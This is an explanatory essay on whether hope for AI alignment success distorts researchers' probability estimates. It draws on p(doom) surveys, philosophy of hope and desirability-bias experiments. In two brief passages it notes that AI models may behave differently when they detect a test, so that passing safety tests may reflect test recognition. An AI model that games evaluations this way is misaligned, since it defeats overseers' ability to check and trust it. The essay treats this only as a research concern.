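# Whether hoping for alignment success distorts probability estimates

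## What would it mean for hope to distort a probability estimate?

AI alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Many people in the field think failure could kill everyone or permanently leave humanity without power over its own future. They are often told to stay hopeful, because few people can keep up long and uncertain work in despair. They are also often told to forecast without bias, because decisions about what to research and how fast to build depend on how likely success is. The two pieces of advice conflict if staying hopeful for months or years raises the probability a person gives to success.

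Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how wanting an outcome relates to expecting it, mostly using elections, sports and card draws. There is much less evidence about AI researchers and their hopes. Both kinds of evidence are easy to misread without a few definitions.

### Credence, hope and optimism

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 1. Alignment success means that advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, so that no catastrophe follows from misaligned goals. Some people don't have a credence ready for such claims. In a September 2026 post, Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, called the current pace of development terrifying and wrote, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction" (reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026).

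Odds are another way to write a probability: the probability divided by one minus itself. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4, or four to one. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and they are useful because evidence adds up on that scale. Bayes' rule says that a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

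log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

Suppose an experimental result is 1.5 times as probable if alignment will succeed as if it will fail. Seeing that result should raise a person's probability of success from 50% to 60%, from 90% to about 93%, or from 10% to about 14%. These are equal changes in log-odds, because the result adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting probability. If hope distorted the estimate, it would add a further amount that no observation supports.

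The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) describes a standard account in which hoping for an outcome means desiring it and believing it is possible. Almost all versions set no lower limit on the probability, so a patient can hope for a cure she thinks very unlikely. Two people can share the desire and the belief while one hopes and the other despairs, so many philosophers add a further condition, such as a way of attending to the outcome or a feeling about it. Here, "hope" means wanting an outcome one thinks possible but not certain, usually with attention, feeling or effort directed at it.

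Optimism differs from hope by definition because it includes a judgement that the good outcome is likely, though people often use the words interchangeably. But Charles Snyder's theory of hope, the most influential in psychology, defines hope as a person's sense of succeeding at their goals and having ways to reach them. Someone who scores high on a questionnaire based on that definition has already reported something close to an expectation, and critics have questioned whether the theory separates hope from optimism.

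In arguments about AI, the word "optimist" has two senses that are easily confused. A temperamental optimist is cheerful and finds it easy to get to work on the problem, while an epistemic optimist thinks catastrophe is unlikely. A researcher can be cheerful while putting the chance of catastrophe at 60%, or lie awake worrying about a chance they put at 2%. Because cheerfulness is generally a pleasant trait, using the same word for both can tempt people to treat a low estimate of catastrophe as a pleasant trait too, rather than as a claim that is right or wrong.

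### What the figures for doom refer to

Researchers more often state p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating it. The scenarios it covers also vary, from extinction through permanent disempowerment to the collapse of civilisation. Civilisation could collapse without humans going extinct, because an AI-driven process that wrecked global institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill the scattered survivors, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues at length.

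Nor is p(doom) one minus the probability of alignment success. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him explaining that this adds the risk from the model itself to the risk from people, organisations and states. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, gave a more detailed breakdown in 2023, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lays out. He put AI takeover at 22%. He also put at 20% the chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points of that from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war. On his numbers, nearly half of the risk of mass death would remain if nobody ever lost control of an AI. Yet the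 list of estimates in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* has him down for 50%. (The breakdown may no longer be his view. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.)

Some current figures show how much the questions differ. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives figures from an expert panel. Other figures come from individual researchers' statements in Zeteo and in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

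| Forecaster | Event | Time limit or condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly lasting, severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100, if AI progress is slow | Median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
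| The same panel | The same event | By 2100, if AI progress is rapid | Median 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% | Zeteo |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction | None stated | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

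Ranking these people by how hopeful they are would be a mistake, because Williams and Hubinger gave estimates for different periods, and Williams attached a condition that Hubinger did not. The event, the deadline and the conditions have to be the same before anyone can ask whether hope changed an estimate.

### The same-evidence test

Hope distorts a probability estimate if the same person, with the same evidence, would give a different number without the hope. For example, if a researcher estimates a 70% chance of alignment success but would estimate 60% without the hope, the distortion is 10 percentage points, or about 0.44 in log-odds.

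"The same evidence" has to mean the evidence available to her. If it meant only what she had read, the test would miss a hope that led her to avoid discouraging papers. Hope can also either raise or lower her estimate, since people sometimes lower their expectations of something they badly want, to soften a disappointment or for fear of jinxing it.

Hope can distort an estimate even if the resulting number is accurate. Suppose someone reads the evidence too pessimistically and arrives at 50%, then raises his estimate out of hope to 60%, which happens to be what a careful reading supports. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is a property of many forecasts together. A forecaster can be well calibrated because two errors cancel.

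The closest effect that psychologists study is desirability bias, which Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, define as a causal influence of preferences on expectations. Wanting an outcome makes a person expect it more. They treat this bias as one kind of motivated reasoning, in which people search for evidence, weigh it, or stop searching in ways that favour the conclusion they want. They also distinguish outcome predictions ("we win") from likelihood judgments ("60%"). A credence in alignment success is a likelihood judgment, so findings from experiments on outcome predictions may not apply to it.

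Experiments on desirability bias change what people want, so they give only indirect evidence about the effects of hope. A researcher who takes the advice to stay hopeful already wanted alignment to succeed, and she would still want it if she despaired. Following the advice changes where she directs her attention and how she feels.

An over-optimistic estimate is not necessarily distorted by hope. People may underestimate their risk of a disease because nobody told them what makes a person vulnerable to it, and removing their wish to be healthy would not change their estimate. A new alignment researcher may likewise be too confident because they have never heard that models can behave differently when they detect a test. Because over-optimism has many causes, Krizan and Windschitl excluded from their review any study that only showed people were over-optimistic.

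A correlation between preference and expectation does not by itself show that hope distorted the expectation. In the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted a Hoover victory. Wishful thinking could produce this pattern, but so could other causes. A voter who has heard good things about a candidate may both like him and expect him to win for that reason, and some voters come to support whoever looks likely to win. Controlling for how much voters know is not enough to rule out these explanations. Krizan and Windschitl (2009) point out in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that a researcher would also have to control for what voters had learned, since one fact about a candidate can raise both liking and expectation while another lowers both.

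The same reversal could happen in alignment. A promising result comes out, a researcher raises her estimate, and she feels more hopeful because she raised it. A survey taken the next week would find hope and high estimates together, even though hope had not distorted the estimates. Comparisons between groups have further problems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people about to attend an event at Harvard gave extinction or severe disempowerment a mean probability of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper's possible explanations include self-selection, a change in the question's wording, different answer formats and more than two years of AI progress, so we can't infer a difference in hope from the gap.

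The last confusion is between a person's credence and the number they state in public. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed in a post reproduced by Zeteo that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while voicing fear to him in private. This is only his account, and the practice need not involve timidity. A contributor to the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* observed that people state only the lower end of their range because it is easier to argue for and is enough to justify the action they want, and that readers then anchor on it. If a speaker believes the risk is 30% and says "at least 10%", his audience takes him for an optimist, but hope need not have affected his credence.

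### When wanting something makes it likelier

So far the forecaster has been a spectator, with no influence on the outcome. A runner who wants to win a race may rightly raise her estimate of winning, because wanting to win motivates her to train. Krizan and Windschitl therefore limit their question to outcomes the forecaster cannot influence. Alignment researchers are somewhere between the runner and the spectator, since their job is to influence the outcome.

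The size of hope's influence on the estimate matters. Suppose a researcher would put alignment success at 60% if her hope led to no extra work. In fact, hope keeps her working, and the extra work raises the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, which justifies an estimate of 60.01%. If she says 70%, her work accounts for only 0.01 of the 10 points she has added, and the rest needs some other explanation. To justify the full increase, her extra work would have to eliminate a quarter of the 40% chance of failure.

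The figure of 0.01 is only an illustration, and it is surely too low for some people. The director of a large laboratory, whose mood spreads to hundreds of staff, might add much more. But only effort that depends on hope counts, so someone who would work just as hard without hope gets no allowance.

She might object that a thousand colleagues, each adding 0.01 points, would together add ten. Perhaps they would, but her estimate should include their work whether or not she is hopeful, so their work can't explain why her hope changes the estimate. She could more plausibly argue that her hope is evidence of theirs. If the evidence that keeps her going also keeps everyone else going, more work will get done than she had assumed. That could justify a higher estimate, but the increase would rest on a belief about her colleagues' effort, which she can check by observing them.

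She could also overrate her own importance. Under the same-evidence test, this counts as distortion only to the extent that she would rate her contribution lower without the hope. People can have an inflated sense of control for reasons unrelated to hope, and any overrating that would remain without it is a different mistake.

### Why the alignment case is hard to check

Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people let their wishes influence a judgment less when they believe someone can or will compare it with the truth. They call this a verifiability constraint, and it usually protects forecasts more than other opinions. Someone who predicts tomorrow's share prices will learn tomorrow whether she was right, while someone who flatters herself about her character may never find out. Estimates of alignment success have rather little of this protection. If the worst happens, there may be nobody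 left to check them, and if it doesn't, survival up to any given date leaves later dates open. Most of the people now answering a question about 2100 will also die before the answer is known.

The constraint may tighten with time, since people tend to think more concretely and critically about outcomes that are near. AI researchers now expect the technology sooner than they used to. According to Portfolio, respondents to the AI Impacts survey in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Respondents in December 2024 gave the same chance by 2042, which is still a long time to wait for feedback.

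Even a clear outcome would be weak evidence of whether hope had distorted an estimate. A weather forecaster's wishes would show up as a pattern over hundreds of days, but alignment succeeds or fails only once, and unlikely things happen. Suppose one researcher puts the probability of success at 90%, another puts it at 60%, and alignment succeeds. Success was 1.5 times as probable on the first researcher's view, so a judge who began undecided between the two would favour the first by only 60 to 40. The judge would also have learned nothing about why either researcher chose their number.

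The evidence so far is ambiguous. A model that passes its safety tests may be well aligned, or it may have learned to recognise tests. Motivated reasoners generally move toward the conclusion they want only as far as they can reasonably justify, and ambiguous evidence can justify a wide range of estimates. Two careful people can therefore disagree by 30 percentage points even if hope affects neither estimate, so a 10-point distortion caused by hope could go unnoticed.

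The obvious way to test for distortion is to make some people want an outcome, make others want the opposite, and compare their estimates. With card draws, experimenters can do this by offering a few dollars for one result or the other. The 1932 election already had voters on both sides, but almost everyone wants alignment to succeed, so there is no real counterpart to the voters who wanted Hoover. An experimenter could still try to vary how hopeful people feel without changing how much they want success or giving them any new reason to think it more likely.

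## Can someone hope strongly without believing success more likely?

In *Finding Hope*, the philosopher Michael Milona retells a case from Adrienne Martin's 2014 book *How We Hope*. Alan and Bess both have apparently terminal cancer and no treatments left to try, so they join an early trial of an experimental drug. Both know the drug has less than a 1% chance of curing them, and they want a cure equally strongly. Alan says he hopes for a cure, but he keeps pointing out how poor his chances are and says he enrolled to help other people. Bess can't help fantasising about her recovery. She says the small chance keeps her spirits up and is the reason she enrolled.

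The story is consistent, so two people could conceivably share a credence and hope very differently. But Martin stipulated the credences. A real patient who behaved like Bess might say "under 1%" because her doctors had said it, while her actual credence had risen to 5%. She would fantasise and enrol just the same. In log-odds, a move from 1% to 5% is nearly four times as large as one from 60% to 70%.

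Philosophers disagree about what separates the two patients. Martin thinks Bess sees her chance as good enough that her wish for a cure gives her a reason to plan and daydream about it. Milona suspects that the story implicitly gives Bess a stronger desire, since a desire's strength can lie in how much it moves someone to act, how much it occupies her mind or how intensely she feels it. Neither attributes the difference to the patients' probability estimates, which Martin stipulates are the same. On Martin's view, Bess's estimate could still change. If she began to doubt that 1% was good enough to plan around, she could lower her standard or raise her estimate, and a higher estimate may be easier to defend to her family.

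### Acting as if the odds were better

Philip Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, starts from the advice that homeowners whose builder has agreed a price of $100,000 for a renovation should plan the rest of their spending as though the work will cost $110,000. They needn't believe the higher figure. They put their actual belief "offline", so that it no longer guides their decisions, and act on the cautious assumption.

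Pettit thinks hope in its fullest sense works the same way. A person wants something but has so little confidence of getting it that she may lose heart. To avoid this, she acts and arranges her attitudes as if it were going to happen, or had a good chance of happening, though her credence can remain at 10%. The assumption also keeps her steady as the evidence improves and worsens from day to day.

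This kind of hope doesn't justify a higher probability estimate. Pettit observes that many people find a 10% chance so depressing that they stop trying properly, and their chance falls below 10%. Hope keeps them trying, so their chance stays at 10%. A hopeful person is therefore right to estimate 10%, and her extra effort doesn't justify saying 20%, because the 10% already includes it.

Pettit himself describes a weak point in the arrangement. Someone acting on a hope may ask a friend not to tell her all the discouraging facts, because she might lose the hope if she heard them. He denies that this is self-deception, since she knows what she is refusing to hear and why. That answers the charge of dishonesty, but her credence can still be too high. Suppose she puts her chance at 10%, and her friend's facts would lower it to 4%. If she would have listened without the hope, the hope accounts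 for the 6-point difference, because the same-evidence test includes evidence that was available to her. If she had refused good and bad news alike, her estimate would be out of date but not biased in either direction. She could try to correct for the bias by lowering her estimate simply because her friend has bad news, but she would then have to keep hoping at the lower estimate.

The pretence could also turn into a belief. Pettit considers a homeowner who takes the advice and comes to believe that the work will cost more, and he says the cautious assumption would still be useful to her. His account allows a hopeful person's credence to stay the same, but it includes nothing that would prevent a change.

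Sabine Döring (2014), in *What May I Hope?*, reads Pettit as describing a resolve to believe that the good outcome is coming, and says this exposes hope to Nietzsche's charge that it is self-deception. That criticism doesn't apply to Pettit, who writes about acting as if. Her practical objection is stronger. If the homeowner thinks she will probably fall into debt and badly wants not to, but acts as if she will stay out of it, she will stop protecting herself against it. Döring also mentions a seriously ill patient who accepts dangerous treatment, which would make no sense if he took his recovery for granted. Pettit can answer this example, because he allows people to act as if there were merely a good chance, and patients do accept dangerous treatments that have a good chance of working. The homeowner's case is harder for him to answer. Even if her credence is exactly right, acting as if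 the odds were better gives her less reason to save, so she could forecast without bias and still make the decisions of someone who was too optimistic.

Other critics doubt that Pettit has described hope at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually see themselves as acting as if their chances were higher. They take their chances as they are and think them good enough to try. Milona adds that hoping differs from resolving to follow a hope. A woman who has hoped for years to perform on Broadway may give up the career for her family's sake and still hope as much as ever. If these critics are right, Pettit's pretence is a discipline that some people add to their hope. It might protect the credence of someone who practises it well, but it wouldn't protect the credences of other people who hope.

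Döring thinks hope is a feeling that presents something good as possible. She compares it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Hope can similarly persist in a person who knows that her chances are tiny, and she is irrational only if she lets the feeling guide what she thinks and does. The comparison clearly illustrates how strong hope can coexist with low credence, but it depends on the person having an independent way to check her chances. Bess can check hers because her doctors can tell her how unlikely a cure is. Someone forecasting an event with no track record has no such figure, so she may rely on the feeling when asked for a probability.

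### When the desire pushes back

Milona holds that a person hopes when her belief that the outcome is possible directly shapes her desire for it. He gives the example of Cynthia, who wants a slice of pie after dinner and assumes she will get one. When she hears that the restaurant often runs out, her desire becomes a hope, and she tries to catch the waiter before anyone else does. A person in despair may also think the outcome possible, but that belief no longer affects what she does or notices.

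Milona uses this account to dispute Martin's explanation of why hope is dangerous. Martin worries that hopeful people become fixated on fantasies of getting what they want, and that if they don't check these fantasies against reality, they may stop planning sensibly or fail to act. Her example is the self-help writer Wallace Wattles, who told his readers to picture the things they wanted as already theirs. Milona replies that Wattles simply had a false belief that imagining things attracts them, whereas hope itself is tied to what the hopeful person thinks is realistic. If a student hopes to go to a decent college and believes the Ivy League is out of reach, her hope will lead her to imagine life at a state university. She may daydream about the Ivy League too, but only as a *Star Trek* fan daydreams about exploring space.

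Milona thinks the real danger is wishful thinking. The belief shapes the desire, and because the two are closely connected, wanting the outcome may also raise the estimate of its probability. This is the most direct way hope could raise a credence, but the belief's effect on the desire doesn't show that there is any effect in the other direction. For example, a forecast of rain makes people want umbrellas, but wanting an umbrella doesn't make them expect more rain. Milona says in a footnote that his suggestion is an empirical claim and that he knows of no data for or against it.

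If Milona is right about wishful thinking, his reply to Martin is weaker than it seems. The student's estimate can restrain her fantasies only if her desire doesn't affect the estimate. Once she has convinced herself that she has a decent chance of getting into the Ivy League, fantasies about it seem realistic to her, and the fixation that worried Martin can follow. Milona also notes that the probability involved in hope is often very imprecise. Someone who would put her chance somewhere between 5% and 20% can go from thinking of it as roughly 8% to roughly 18% without noticing that she has changed her mind.

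Some strong hopes may distort probability estimates less. Milona discusses people who hope for a racially just society while expecting never to see one. Their hope can coexist with grief and bitterness, and it may take up little of an ordinary day. It is still deep, because it takes over when they have a chance to act against injustice. A desire that is mostly in the background presumably has fewer chances to bias the estimate than one that fills someone's thoughts.

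### Taking a risk on the same odds

Catherine Rioux's *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2022) explains how hope could change what people do without changing their credence. She imagines two aspiring novelists, Gabriel and Jules, whose manuscripts have been rejected by the same six publishers. They want success equally strongly and agree that it is unlikely. Jules gives up and looks for other work, while Gabriel revises his manuscript and keeps sending it out. Rioux thinks Gabriel pays more attention to how good success would be than to how improbable it is, which leads him to favour a course of action that might go very well, whereas Jules favours one that is very likely to go fairly well.

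She states the difference using the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. In the ordinary theory, if failure is worth 0 and success is worth V, then trying is worth V multiplied by the probability of success, p. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where the function r expresses the person's attitude to risk:

ordinary value of trying = p × V

risk-weighted value of trying = r(p) × V

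(When there are more than two possible outcomes, the calculation starts from the value of the worst one. It then adds each step up to a better outcome, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.)

Suppose that becoming a novelist is worth 100, failing is worth 0, and Jules and Gabriel could each take an ordinary job worth 20. Both put their chance of success at 10%. If Jules is neutral about risk, r(p) is p, so trying is worth 10 to him and he should take the job. If Gabriel's r(p) is the square root of p, then r(0.1) is about 0.32, so trying is worth about 32 to him and he should keep writing. They should choose differently even though they share the same probability and values. But Gabriel's attitude doesn't justify trying no matter how low the odds. If his chance were 1%, trying would be worth only 10 to him, and he should take the job too. Rioux likewise says that hope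 can't make perseverance rational in the direst situations.

She is answering Cheshire Calhoun, who could see no acceptable way for hope to affect a decision because it seemed that hope would have to distort the probability. In Buchak's theory, the attitude to risk is an input separate from the probability. Philosophers who accept only the ordinary theory will say that Gabriel is making a mistake, but it needn't be a mistake about his chances.

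Gabriel's credence could still rise if he inferred it from his own behaviour. With a 10% credence and his attitude to risk, he acts like a risk-neutral person who thinks he has a 32% chance. A friend who guessed Gabriel's credence from his persistence would guess too high. Gabriel could make the same inference about himself and decide that he must think his chances are decent if he has given up years of salary.

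Hope could also distort Gabriel's estimate through his attention. Calhoun warned that someone who focuses on the goal will ignore discouraging news. Rioux answers that a person can think about the odds less often and still respond to new evidence, though she concedes that this is difficult and that not everyone who perseveres will manage it. If Gabriel skims his next rejection letter because he would rather think about being published, he may miss a reason to lower his 10% estimate.

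By paying attention, a hopeful person can also find evidence that a less hopeful person would miss. Rioux borrows another case from a television drama, in which a couple's son disappears on holiday. Eight years later, the mother has stopped looking, but the father is still searching when he sees a recent photograph of a boy in a headscarf with the unique insignia made for their son. He should now think it more likely that his son is alive. His hope may have helped him find the photograph, but he raises his credence because of the headscarf, and the mother should raise hers too if she sees the photograph.

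Rioux's account can explain only some cases, for two reasons. It covers only hopes of bringing something about through one's own efforts, so she excludes Bess, who can't make the drug work. She also distinguishes hope from what the philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul call epistemic resilience, a tendency to require unusually strong evidence before lowering one's first favourable estimate. A resilient person's credence will stay high for longer after bad news, but if she would be just as stubborn without the hope, then hope isn't keeping it high. With a real novelist on his seventh rejection, it would be hard to tell whether hope or resilience was responsible.

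### Hoping and being hopeful

People sometimes say, "I hope so, but I'm not hopeful." Jack Kwong, in *How to theorize about Hope*, argues that this makes sense because hoping and being hopeful are different. Hoping requires only that a person be aware of wanting something they think possible, while being hopeful also requires them to feel or think positively, on balance, about the chances of getting it. A prisoner hours from execution can hope that the governor will pardon him without feeling at all good about his chances. A city dweller who can't help a tourist find a shop can sincerely hope she will find it without thinking about her chances.

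In *Hope and Hopefulness*, Kwong says that Alan and Bess both hope to be cured, but only Bess is hopeful. He insists that feeling good about one's chances isn't the same as thinking them high, since Bess feels good about a chance of under 1%. But he also says she might explain her feeling by saying that God is looking out for her, that the researchers could make an unexpected breakthrough, or that her DNA could be unusually receptive to the drug.

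These reasons bear on how likely she is to recover. If she believes that God favours her recovery, she presumably thinks she has a better chance than the patient in the next bed. A breakthrough and receptive DNA are two of the ways the trial could cure her, so a sensible estimate of under 1% already includes them. If she goes over them one at a time, feels better about her chances and then raises her estimate, she has counted them twice. A careful person could make this mistake, because each possibility is real.

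Hopefulness can also follow from a higher estimate. Kwong describes an oboe player waiting with two other musicians to hear who has won a competition. When the judges give third place to the favourite, she becomes very hopeful. Her chances have improved, so she would be right to raise her estimate even if she felt no more hopeful.

The distinction between hoping and being hopeful matters for anyone who advises others to stay hopeful. In Kwong's sense, the condemned man can hope while fully expecting to die, so a person can follow advice to keep hoping even if she thinks success is very unlikely. To follow advice to be hopeful, she has to feel good about her chances. If she also has to estimate those chances, she has a reason to want a high estimate.

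### Picturing success

Luc Bovens, whose 1999 paper started much of the recent discussion, holds that hoping requires some mental imaging as well as a belief and a desire. In a passage Kwong quotes, he says that imagining a good outcome gives people the pleasure of anticipation and can lead them to realise that what they hoped for isn't worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, for Bovens, hope helps people understand themselves. On this view, people can learn from imagining an outcome, but mostly about what they want.

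Someone who hopes strongly may distort her estimate by treating the imagined benefits of success as evidence that it will happen. Rioux repeats Martin's example of a writer trying to get pregnant, who pictures herself on the front porch, working on her first novel while her baby naps. She realizes that motherhood might enrich her writing, which gives her a new reason to want a child but not to expect one. Imagining how to reach a goal, however, can make success more likely. If a student pictures herself applying to college and thinks of a better way to write her personal statement, she has improved her chances and can reasonably raise her estimate slightly.

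Andrew Chignell's account of hope uses a kind of attention in place of the imagery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a hopeful person tends to focus on the outcome as possible, while a despairing person focuses on it as improbable. Bess and Alan can each do this without believing anything false, because a cure with a chance of under 1% is both possible and improbable. But thinking of a cure as possible doesn't involve thinking about how likely it is, so if Bess does this for months and rarely recalls the figure, she may well misremember it.

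### Hope that deceives

Philosophers have long recognised self-deceptive hope as a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Plato's remark about "gullible hope" and Aquinas's observation that inexperience and drunkenness both encourage hope. Descartes defined hope as including a disposition to think the outcome likely, though not certain. By that definition, Bess couldn't hope for a cure unless she were disposed to think one likely, so hope and credence are independent only under the weaker concept that most philosophers use now.

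A strong hope needn't involve any degree of self-deception, which Pettit describes as ranging from hiding something one knows beyond doubt to merely deciding not to look for evidence that might disturb a belief. Döring discusses parents who can't stop hoping that their abducted child will come home. She doesn't think them irrational for being unable to stop, provided they don't think and act as if the child's return were certain.

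Hopeful people are poor judges of whether hope has affected their own estimates. Someone who has deceived herself about her chances will sincerely deny it. A patient may even repeat the correct odds her doctor gave her and still put off writing a will because she doesn't really believe them. So a hopeful person's statement that hope has not affected her estimate is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

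### What people can do and what they usually do

One coherent example is enough to establish the conceptual claim that hope need not raise credence, and Alan and Bess are such an example on the usual modern definition of hope. Inventing more patients can't establish that hope usually doesn't raise credence, because that is a psychological claim about how often real people's estimates move, and how far.

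Pettit and Rioux have shown how a person could in principle keep pursuing a goal with a 10% chance of success and still estimate the chance at 10%. Philosophical argument can't settle how many people manage this, or whether the feedback from desire to belief that Milona describes is common and large or too rare to worry about. Answering those questions takes psychological research.

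## Does wanting an outcome raise the estimate people give it?

Experimenters can use card draws to vary what people want and see whether their forecasts change. R. Marks did this with children in 1951, in what Krizan and Windschitl describe as perhaps the first experiment of its kind, and psychologists have run versions of it since.

### The marked-card experiment

Marks used five pairs of card packs. Both packs in a pair had the same share of picture cards, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. A child gained a point for drawing a picture from one pack in the pair (the "winning" pack) and lost a point for drawing one from the other (the "losing" pack). Marks told the children the share of pictures in each pack. Before each draw she asked whether they expected to pick a picture, and stressed that she meant what they really believed would happen.

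A picture was equally likely to come from either pack in a pair, so the children had no reason to answer differently for the two packs. But when 10% of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected to draw one from the winning pack, and none from the losing pack. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Across all the packs, 61% of them expected a marked card when it would gain them points, compared with 48% when it would lose them points.

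In 1954 the psychologist Julian Rotter objected that wanting a card might only make people more likely to say it would come up, since nobody had given them a reason to separate their expectations from their wishes. Later experimenters told or paid participants to be accurate, and most still found the effect. Another worry was that people who drew their own cards may have felt some control over the result. Budescu and Bruderman had the experimenter draw the cards for some participants, and in two of their three experiments this made no difference to the predictions.

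Even if the children meant what they said, their answers don't show how likely they thought a picture was. A child who says "picture" about a pack in which 10% of the cards are pictures may know that she will probably be wrong. She has to say something, and she may prefer to name the card she wants.

### Pooling the experiments

In 2007, Krizan and Windschitl reviewed 17 reports of experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome they could not influence. They analysed outcome predictions separately from likelihood judgments, and games of chance separately from "naturalistic" events such as contests and stock market movements.

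| Event | Forecast | Samples | People | Average effect of wanting the outcome | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of chance | Outcome prediction | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| Game of chance | Likelihood judgment | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Naturalistic | Likelihood judgment | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

The odds ratio compares the odds that people predict an outcome when they want it with the odds that they predict it when they don't. Suppose 30% of people predict a marked card when it would cost them money, which is odds of 0.30 divided by 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.26 gives odds of about 0.97, so 49% would predict the same card if it would earn them money. This is a large change, even though the 2.26 leaves out the children in Marks's study, whose odds ratio of 15.9 was so extreme that Krizan and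 Windschitl excluded it. However, the 30% and 49% are shares of people who predict the card, not probabilities that anyone gave.

For likelihood judgments, g is the difference between the average judgments divided by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the judgments vary. If the standard deviation were 15 percentage points, a g of 0.01 would be a difference of 0.15 points, and a g of 0.20 would be a difference of 3 points. So in games of chance, wanting a card made people much more likely to predict it but on average did not raise the probability they gave it.

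The effects averaged 0.01, but they differed widely between studies. Half were negative, meaning that people gave lower probabilities to the outcomes they wanted. When Pruitt and Hoge asked people in 1965 how likely a light was to flash, they found a g of 0.55 among those who had no reward for accuracy. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu found −0.63 when people judged the chance of drawing a coloured bead from a jar. The results varied by more than sampling error would explain, so wanting an outcome may raise estimates in some conditions and lower them in others. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the method used to calculate them assumes that every study measured the same underlying effect.

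Bar-Hillel and Budescu repeatedly looked for the effect and called it "elusive". In four experiments with games of chance, they found either no effect on probabilities or a weak one in the opposite direction. They then tried more realistic events. People who imagined owning stock in one of two firms competing for a contract didn't rate that firm as more likely to win. When one outcome would earn participants a ticket for a $75 lottery, they did give it a slightly higher probability (g = 0.15). The effect was absent again when the ticket depended on whether the Dow Jones index would move by 20 points in a week. But that study also offered a $20 prize to the most accurate participant, and participants' comments suggested that trying to win it might have suppressed the bias.

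Other researchers found larger effects with contests. Price assigned people to one of two darts teams, let them watch everyone throw once, and asked them for the probability that each of two contestants would land closer to the bullseye. People gave their own team's contestants probabilities 3 to 10 percentage points higher than members of the other team did. These differences correspond to g values of 0.67 and 1.30 in his two experiments. A difference of a few points can produce a large g when people's estimates vary little, so we can't tell from g alone how far a probability moved.

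Klein offered people $15 if one of two competitors won a ten-round contest at estimating numbers of dots. Some gave a probability straight away, and the prize had no effect on it. Others first learned that the competitor they were judging had won the opening round. These people gave a higher probability if that competitor's victory would earn them the prize. Klein's result suggests that wanting an outcome affects estimates through the way people use evidence, so there may be little effect when they have no evidence to interpret. (There is a possible flaw in the experiment. Participants believed they had already beaten the competitor they wanted to win, which could have affected their opinion of that person's ability.)

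Krizan and Windschitl ran a trivia contest in which people would earn more if their teammate won. People were too optimistic about their teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music. Despite the incentive, they gave their teammate no better chance than the opponent overall.

For naturalistic events, the simple average of the five available g values is 0.52, but the weighted average is only 0.20 because the studies with the most weight found the smaller effects. Two of Bar-Hillel and Budescu's null results are missing from both averages because their article didn't give enough information to calculate an effect size. It is reasonable to conclude that wanting an outcome can raise a probability estimate by a few points when people have to judge the evidence for themselves, but five mixed samples can't establish how often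 this happens.

People's bets may not accurately show what they believe. In a version of the card experiment by Irwin and Snodgrass, 62% of participants bet more on marked cards they wanted than on ones they didn't want, and 22.5% did the reverse. But Krizan and Windschitl point out that people may dislike betting on an outcome that would also cost them money, because they would win and lose at the same time. Someone with this dislike would appear to have a biased credence even if her credence exactly matched the share of marked cards.

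### Wishful guesses

Card players can easily give an unbiased probability. If the experimenter says that four of the ten cards are marked, they can answer "40%", and they may feel they are being tested on whether they know this. It is less obvious how to turn "four out of ten" into a prediction about a single card. The best policy is to always predict the more common kind of card, but many people don't do this.

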